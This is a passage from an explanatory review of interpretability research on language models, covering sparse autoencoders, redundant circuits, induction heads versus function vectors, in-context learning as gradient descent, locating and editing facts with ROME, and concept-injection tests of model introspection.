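| Making targeted changes to the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version was less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target at a right angle to its start. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every target is nearly at a right angle to the start, so these autoencoders could learn a lot. Even so, if benchmark scores barely change under such a restriction, they are weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

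Researchers can check an autoencoder's directions against the true features only in artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated lists of 100 activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 67 per cent of the variation but found almost none of the features; one of the three found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variation. The best found 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

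This test assumes that the superposition hypothesis is true and that a network has 32 times as many features as activations. Earlier studies used a ratio of about 2, which makes the problem much easier. Nobody knows the ratio in a real language model. The success of the fourth type shows that the method can work under the right conditions, but someone studying a real network has no list of true features for checking whether those conditions hold.

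There is also direct evidence that the features depend on the researcher's choices. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same language model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder captured information missing from a smaller one, and some of the larger one's features were combinations of simpler features.

As of 2026, the evidence supports using sparse autoencoders to explore a network and suggest hypotheses. Companies have also found practical uses for them. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire described deploying probes based on sparse autoencoders at the Japanese technology company Rakuten to detect personal data. There is weaker support for the claim that sparse autoencoders recover a network's own concepts, because partly random autoencoders do almost as well on the benchmarks the claim's supporters had relied on.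 Researchers could still revive the claim with a test that a trained autoencoder passes and partly random ones clearly fail.

### Redundant pathways

Researchers who intervene on a network avoid some of these problems, but redundancy causes others. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. If a network has two pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, either one passes this test.

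*Dead Salmons* works through a minimal case. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. One candidate circuit contains only A, another only B, and a third contains both. Researchers ablate the units outside a circuit by setting them to 0.

| Test | Whole network | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
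| X is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X is 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| X is 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct one and leaves a tie between A and B, which no rule can break fairly because the two units are interchangeable. Forcing each unit to 1 identifies the correct circuit, since only the circuit with both units predicts all four results.

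In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether more than one explanation could fit the same neural network. They used networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that the team could check every candidate explanation. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The team also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. Incompatible circuits remained even after the team required them to be both accurate and minimal.

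These small networks show that a circuit can pass a demanding test even when other circuits would pass it too, but they don't show how common the problem is in large language models. Larger networks have more room for redundancy, and researchers have already seen later components compensate for ablated ones in language models. The remedy from the table is also harder to apply in larger networks, because researchers need to know where the second pathway is and when it becomes active to know which unit to force.

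### Proposed standards

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should have to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists usually do. For the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, these include the assumptions that no other pathway contributes and that patching does not activate a dormant one. Under their proposal, a paper's abstract would state whether the claim is causal and how the authors established it. The main text would list the assumptions in a separate section, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

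To show the need for this, they examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good score, such as one for how faithfully a circuit reproduces the network's output, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. Three did so in part. The other two clearly separated the score from the claim, and both were about the failings of such scores.

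A larger audit of 30 papers also found none with a section on assumptions. It counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the team resolved disagreements between its two coders. But the coders saw only the abstracts and basic details such as the year, so they could not have found a separate section in the main text, and their failure to find one adds almost nothing to the earlier result. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The evidence for a widespread problem therefore rests mainly on ten papers that Lin and Liu chose deliberately and a single person coded.

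The proposal doesn't depend much on these figures, because readers need to know what a causal claim assumes before they can judge it. Lin and Liu discuss the objection that authors would fill the new section with stock phrases, and answer that reviewers should insist on real assumptions and tests. Journals would have to check whether reviewers do this.

Asiaee addresses estimation error in intervention tests. Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often someone looks, but the simplest version is wider. For 2,000 tests with scores between 0 and 1, it extends 0.07 either way, compared with about 0.03 for a simple 95 per cent interval that assumes a fixed sample size. A more elaborate version narrows the interval when scores vary little, and in tests of GPT-2 Small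 it extended only about 0.005 either way.

With that version, Asiaee could guarantee that a circuit of 13 attention heads recovers at least 95 per cent of the correct behaviour on sentences like the one about Mary and John. But the same guarantee also held for circuits of 3, 7, 9 and 11 heads. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes an estimate reliable but does not show that the explanation is the right one.

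The guarantee also applies only to the chosen kind of intervention. Asiaee shrank an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then replaced some of their activations with those from another image. The smaller network gave the same answer as the original 99 per cent of the time when each activation had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, but only 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. A claim that the smaller network is faithful to the original therefore means little without information about how severe the test was.

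### One true algorithm or useful predictions

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Researchers who take this literally think a network runs a particular algorithm and their job is to find it. Others ask only for a simplified model that predicts what the network will do, including after an intervention. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction in 2025, when it stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and began to judge its methods by how well they perform on practical tasks.

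*Dead Salmons* sides with the pragmatists. It proposes that researchers first declare which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They can then look for the explanation with the smallest error and report all the candidates if several do equally well. This allows different explanations for different purposes. It also allows researchers to choose questions that favour the explanation they already prefer, although they must at least make that choice public.

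Researchers who seek the true algorithm can accept most of this, because they too need evidence that singles out one explanation. Pragmatists can't ignore non-identifiability if they intend to change a network. In the example with two pathways, the circuit with only A predicts every ordinary output correctly. But an engineer who relied on it to stop the network from outputting 1 would disable A, and the network would still output 1.

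## Disputed explanations of what language models do inside

Researchers agree that language models can pick up a task from examples in a prompt, recall facts, and sometimes describe their own internal states correctly. They dispute the mechanisms proposed to explain each of these abilities.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

If someone types "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model will probably continue with "small". Its weights haven't changed, so it must have inferred the task from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it attracted wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

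Researchers commonly measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of right answers the model gives after a handful of examples. The other is how much better the model predicts later tokens (words or pieces of words) than earlier ones in ordinary text. The loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th.

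"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that most in-context learning comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern by finding what followed the current word earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. An attention head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer attends to "Dursley" because of this mark and raises its logit. The procedure works for any pair of words, even in random text. It needs two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output.

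Literal copying can't produce "small" in the first example. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that in large models the head can match similar situations instead of identical words.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 models studied during training. Induction heads appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text grew in the same period from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

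This was only a correlation, so the team also altered the design of the models to let a head see each word together with the previous one, which makes an induction head possible with a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

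The team did not run this ablation on its largest models and described its evidence for those models as correlational. It also acknowledged that the sudden change might instead be the moment when a model first learns to combine layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too.

### Induction heads against function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a second candidate. Some attention heads produce an output, called a function vector, that represents a whole task, such as "give the opposite". When researchers add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model can often still do the task. Only some of these heads are also induction heads.

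Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, giving every head a score for each type. For the induction score, they showed the model a random string of tokens twice and measured how strongly the head attended, on the second pass, to the token that had followed the current one on the first. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

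The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score were mostly different heads, and in seven of the models the two groups did not overlap. But the function-vector heads usually had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so removing many heads with high induction scores also removes some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt disabled 1 to 20 per cent of the models' heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling induction heads hurt accuracy more than disabling random heads. But in models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did no more damage than disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably.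 The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

The result was the opposite when measured by the loss on later tokens. In most models with several hundred million weights or more, disabling induction heads raised this loss more than disabling function-vector heads did, though the difference was smaller in the larger models. Olsson and colleagues had chosen this measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. Their result holds up fairly well for what they measured, but other researchers had come to treat it as an explanation of few-shot accuracy too.

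The comparison is weakened by how heads were selected, because the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score measures where it directs attention in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selecting heads and for testing them, but heads that help with one set of few-shot tasks will probably help with another, whatever they compute. The experiment therefore supports the claim that induction heads are not the main cause of few-shot accuracy more strongly than it supports any account of how function-vector heads work.

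Induction heads may still be necessary during training. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Suppressing induction heads during training would test this.

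Later results mostly support this division of roles. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that, in three further models, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks and induction heads mattered more for the loss on later tokens. Induction heads are also important for some artificial tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to learn the structure of synthetic token sequences from context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance.

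*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that disabling the top 2 per cent of induction heads hurts in-context learning more than disabling random heads. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's result, because they found the same effect until they separated induction heads from function-vector heads.

Even for copying, induction heads are only part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. Disabling the strongest one significantly reduced copying in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. Disabling the other main component of the same layer, which processes each token separately, did at least as much damage.

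The two mechanisms may also overlap. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that are given sums whose answers are all one too high and learn to add the extra one. The attention heads responsible work much like induction heads, but carry forward an operation instead of a word. Similar heads appear in three other models from the Llama and Mistral families.

The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still uses induction heads as a case study and says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle. This reasonably describes how models continue repeated patterns, but the evidence from the models researchers have tested no longer supports induction heads as the main explanation of few-shot accuracy.

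### Does the model run gradient descent on the prompt?

Induction heads look up information from earlier in the prompt. Another proposed explanation of how a model learns from examples in its prompt is that it uses gradient descent, the method that set its own weights, to train a small model on them. In this account, the small model exists only in the network's activations, and the network's weights stay fixed.

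The idea comes from a mathematical result by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose that the examples are pairs of numbers x and y, and that the small model predicts y as W × x. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η on N examples changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) × Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ) × xᵢ

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting W of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the first step gives ΔW = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. For a new input of 3, the small model then predicts 3, while the right answer is 6. A second step would bring the prediction to 4.5.

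The same prediction can be calculated without writing down W, by multiplying each example's y by the product of its x and the new input, adding the results and scaling the total, which gives 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. This is a sum over the examples, each weighted by how well it matches the new input. An attention head computes the same kind of sum without the usual step that makes the weights add up to 1. One layer can therefore perform one step of gradient descent, and several layers can perform several steps.

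Von Oswald's team then trained small attention-only networks on problems of this kind, typically with ten examples of ten input values each. A trained one-layer network's predictions were almost identical to those from one step of gradient descent. The network's weights also matched the construction, apart from differences that don't change the calculation.

This is unusually strong evidence for a mechanism in a network, but the network was tiny, had a simplified form of attention and was given only regression problems. The team hypothesised that language models learn in context in a similar way, but expected its findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) offers a rival explanation even for regression, arguing that trained networks use a faster method that uses the curvature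 of the loss as well as its slope.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether any of this applies to ordinary language models. They distinguished two claims that had become confused: that some set of weights makes a network perform gradient descent, and that training on ordinary text produces such weights. Von Oswald's team had proved the first claim for its simplified attention layer.

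Researchers first examined the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. If the model followed the construction, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some of its matrices would be zero, but far fewer were even close to zero. This rules out a literal copy of the construction, though different weights could perform the same calculation in a less tidy way.

Their second test changed the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference. When the team showed LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its predictions varied noticeably, and more than those of copies of the model trained with two versions of gradient descent that can depend on order.

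Finally, the team compared what the model predicted after reading a few examples with what it predicted after training on them. It trained either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, chosen to resemble the supposed small model inside. The ten most probable next tokens after reading had less in common with the ten after training than with the ten after reading the same examples in another order. Training on so few examples also worked badly:

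| Task | Accuracy after training on 8 examples | Accuracy after training on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (AGNews) | 42% | 69% |
| Sentiment of a film review (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 36% | 65% |
| Whether a writer is committed to a claim (CB) | 39% | 72% |

A model given a few examples in its prompt performed about as well as one trained on 512. It seems likely that the prompted model recognises a task it has already learned, while a model trained by gradient descent on eight examples mostly memorises them.

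These results are strong evidence against the claim that reading examples is equivalent to training the whole model on them. They are weaker evidence against the claim that reading examples trains a small model hidden inside the network, because Shen and colleagues concede that they could not search every possible part of the network for one. Defenders can also explain why the order of the examples matters. Language models read from left to right, so they process each example without access to later ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that theorists have shown that under this restriction the construction becomes a form of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time, so the result can depend on their order. To make this reply progressive in Lakatos's sense, defenders would have to predict how much each order changes a real language model's answers.

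The dispute remains open. The same survey describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the gradient-descent account "still-debated". More recent proposals tend to claim less. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that when a prompt contains earlier answers and their scores, attention can imitate a training method that makes high-scoring answers more likely, but that the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

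### Where a model keeps a fact

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model will continue with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where the model retrieves this fact. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feed-forward part, usually called an MLP, which processes each token separately. They hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, here the end of "Needle".

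Their main method, causal tracing, is a form of patching. The researchers corrupt the original sentence by adding random noise to the name, then restore one activation to its original value and measure how much of the answer's probability comes back.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the model's layer 15 state at the last token of the name brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. The MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points at this token, and attention only 1.6.

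The team then tried to rewrite facts with a method it called ROME. It treats one of the weight matrices in an MLP as a memory that turns a key (the subject) into a value (what the model knows about it). In the simplest case, the matrix is a single row of weights W = (2, 7), the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0) and the stored value is 2 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 2, which stands for Seattle. To store 5, for Paris, one adds the missing 3 in the direction of the key:

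new W = (2, 7) + 3 × (1, 0) = (5, 7)

A subject with the key (0, 1) still gets 7, so that fact is unchanged, but a subject with the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) now gets 8.6 instead of 6.8. ROME therefore uses statistics on keys from Wikipedia text to adjust the direction of the change so that it disturbs other memories as little as possible.

After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time on one standard test. That result alone is weak evidence about where the model stores facts, because ordinary training of a single layer achieved 99.6 per cent. Unlike the edits made by that training, ROME's also carried over well to paraphrases.

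#### Editing works in the wrong places too

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing the fact should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

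Tracing results were practically unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, ROME's default for the model tested, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing placed there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success. The tracing result explained 1.6 per cent on its own and added only 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

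These percentages need careful reading because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explained was probably the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods, measures of success and kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, as well as a second model and a second set of facts. Across these editing methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. This left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

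The experiment refutes the claim that tracing shows which layer to edit. It also removes an argument that information is stored where tracing locates it. Many researchers had edited a component, seen the model's answer change, and taken this as confirmation that the component stores the information, but an edit that works almost anywhere can't confirm a particular location. Like a production test, a successful edit shows that a component can produce an outcome but not that it normally does.

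Meng and colleagues' tracing results still hold. Restoring the middle MLPs brings back the answer, so these MLPs carry information about the fact to later layers, which use it. Hase and colleagues accept this and suggest why editing also works in other layers. Each layer adds its contribution to a running total that passes through the network, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others have added. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact. This fits the later result fairly well, though edits to GPT-J also succeeded far outside the middle layers.

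*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) also complicates the tracing results, because it found that the most important layer for a fact changed with the wording. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that layer was 16, 12 or 20, depending on the sentence. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, it was 18 or 14. These are only a few examples, but if a model stored a fact in one layer, rewording should not change which layer matters most.

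*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most in tracing were also the best to edit (correlation 0.98). In Dream, editing worked in a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method does not explain the difference. The LLaDA result compares averages over many facts, so it does not contradict Hase's. Tracing can indicate a good range of layers on average and still be useless for deciding where to edit a particular fact.

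If edits work in most early and middle layers, choosing layers for a poor reason does little harm, and nobody has much incentive to stop. This may be why the practice of choosing them by causal tracing has outlasted its original justification. *Moir* (2026), a paper on a new editing method, still uses causal tracing to choose a block of seven layers in each of six models.

### Can a model observe its own states?

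Language models readily describe what they are "thinking", but they could produce such descriptions without observing anything inside themselves, because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about thoughts. To test whether a model is observing its own processing, researchers need to know what is happening inside it independently of what it says.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic researchers tested whether a model could notice an internal state they had created. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations. In some trials they added a pattern of activation associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in control trials they added nothing. Then they asked the model whether it noticed anything.

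Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported detecting an injected thought and named the right concept. Anthropic put its success rate at about 20 per cent with the best settings, and some other models succeeded less often. The model reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The paper does not treat all of the model's statements as reliable. For instance, the wording of the prompt may have suggested its description of the thought as "overly intense".

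The reliability of the model's reports depends on its false-alarm rate as well as its 20 per cent success rate. If injections and controls are equally common and the model reports a thought in 1 per cent of controls, about 95 per cent of its reports are correct (0.20 / 0.21). If it reports a thought in 10 per cent of controls, only two thirds are correct.

#### Explanations without monitoring

Control trials, which contain no injection, rule out lucky guessing but not every effect of the injection itself. An injected pattern for "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread", whatever the question. If strong injections also make it more likely to answer yes, the two effects together can produce "Yes, I notice a thought about bread" without the model monitoring its internal states. A better control is to inject the concept and ask unrelated questions whose right answer is no. Anthropic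 ran such a control and reported no general tendency to say yes.

Outside researchers have reproduced the basic result. In December 2025 Ely Hahami and two colleagues ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model with public weights. It named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials, as Opus 4.1 had. But its performance collapsed when they asked only whether they had injected anything, or let it choose the concept from a list. A model that monitors its states should do better on both questions than at naming the concept unaided, so this looks more like the injection simply making the model say the word. However, the model could tell weak injections from strong ones, with up to 70 per cent accuracy on a four-point scale, against 25 per cent for guessing. It therefore had some information about its altered state but could not use it for every question.

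The result for Llama does not show that Opus 4.1 works the same way, since a larger model might succeed by monitoring rather than leakage. To find out, researchers would have to locate and disable the components that register an injection. If Opus 4.1 monitors itself, it should then stop reporting injections but remain just as likely to write about the injected concept in an ordinary conversation.

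Scoring these abilities separately helps. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of injected concepts, uses separate marking instructions for whether the model detects an injection, for whether it also names the concept, and for trials in which it has to name one. The paper prints these instructions and the prompt in full, so other teams can run the same test on other models.

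Even if a model can clearly detect a pattern that researchers inject, it might be unable to report on its everyday computations, which are what people usually want to ask about. Researchers choose the strength of the injected pattern, and the pattern may be unlike anything that occurs when the model processes or generates text normally. Forcing a worm's neuron to fire far outside its natural range has the same drawback.

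In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on a "global workspace" in language models, a term borrowed from a theory of human consciousness. This is a recent claim by one team, and outside researchers need to run familiar tests on it. Information in a workspace should be available to many different tasks, including reports about the model's own state. Removing it should disrupt all of those tasks but leave simpler processing intact. A network with random weights should show nothing similar.

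### Why these claims are hard to retire

Only Anthropic can inject a concept into Claude Opus 4.1, because the company does not publish the model's weights. Everyone else has to use open models, which are often much smaller. If they fail to reproduce the result, Anthropic's supporters can say that the ability appears only in more capable models. This may be true, but people without access to one can't check. Publishing the prompts helps others copy the procedure, but doesn't let them examine the original model. An outside team could repeat the key experiments if Anthropic gave it temporary access to the weights, without releasing them publicly.

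Companies also replace their models within months. By the time a careful replication is ready, the original model may no longer be in use, and if the company withdraws it, outsiders can't even query it. Open models such as GPT-J avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

The hardest problem is deciding which models a result applies to. Yin and Steinhardt's largest model had 7 billion weights, and the most advanced systems are far larger. Results also differ between models of similar size, as with the two that fill in missing words. Defenders of a claim about "language models" can therefore maintain it after almost any single failure, because they can always name a model in which nobody has tested it.

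Some of these differences lead to testable predictions. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, the advantage of function-vector heads grew with model size. This implies that the advantage should be at least as large in an open model with 70 billion parameters as in the smaller models they tested, and the claim can be proved wrong if it isn't. Dismissing an unfavourable model as too small or too old, without making a new prediction, would be a degenerating repair.

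The table compares the three cases on the five tests.

| Test | Learning from examples | Location of facts | Reports about internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Robust in many models | Tracing and editing both work in several models | Naming a concept repeated in a small open model; simple detection failed there |
| Identity of the component | Induction heads are easy to find; no gradient-descent procedure identified in an ordinary language model | Middle MLPs play a part, but the traced layer can change with the wording | Whether a separate monitor exists is unsettled |
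| Intervention | Function-vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, induction heads mostly for later tokens | Restoring middle MLPs brings facts back, but edits also work elsewhere | Injections change the reports, possibly without monitoring |
| Numerical prediction | Gradient descent fits small regression networks closely and LLaMA-7B poorly | Tracing says almost nothing about which layer to edit for a given fact | The monitoring account predicts no particular success rate |
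| Comparison with rivals | Induction heads lost to function-vector heads on few-shot accuracy; gradient descent is still in dispute | Storage spread over many layers fits better than storage in one | Leakage of the injected concept explains some results, but perhaps not the sense of strength |
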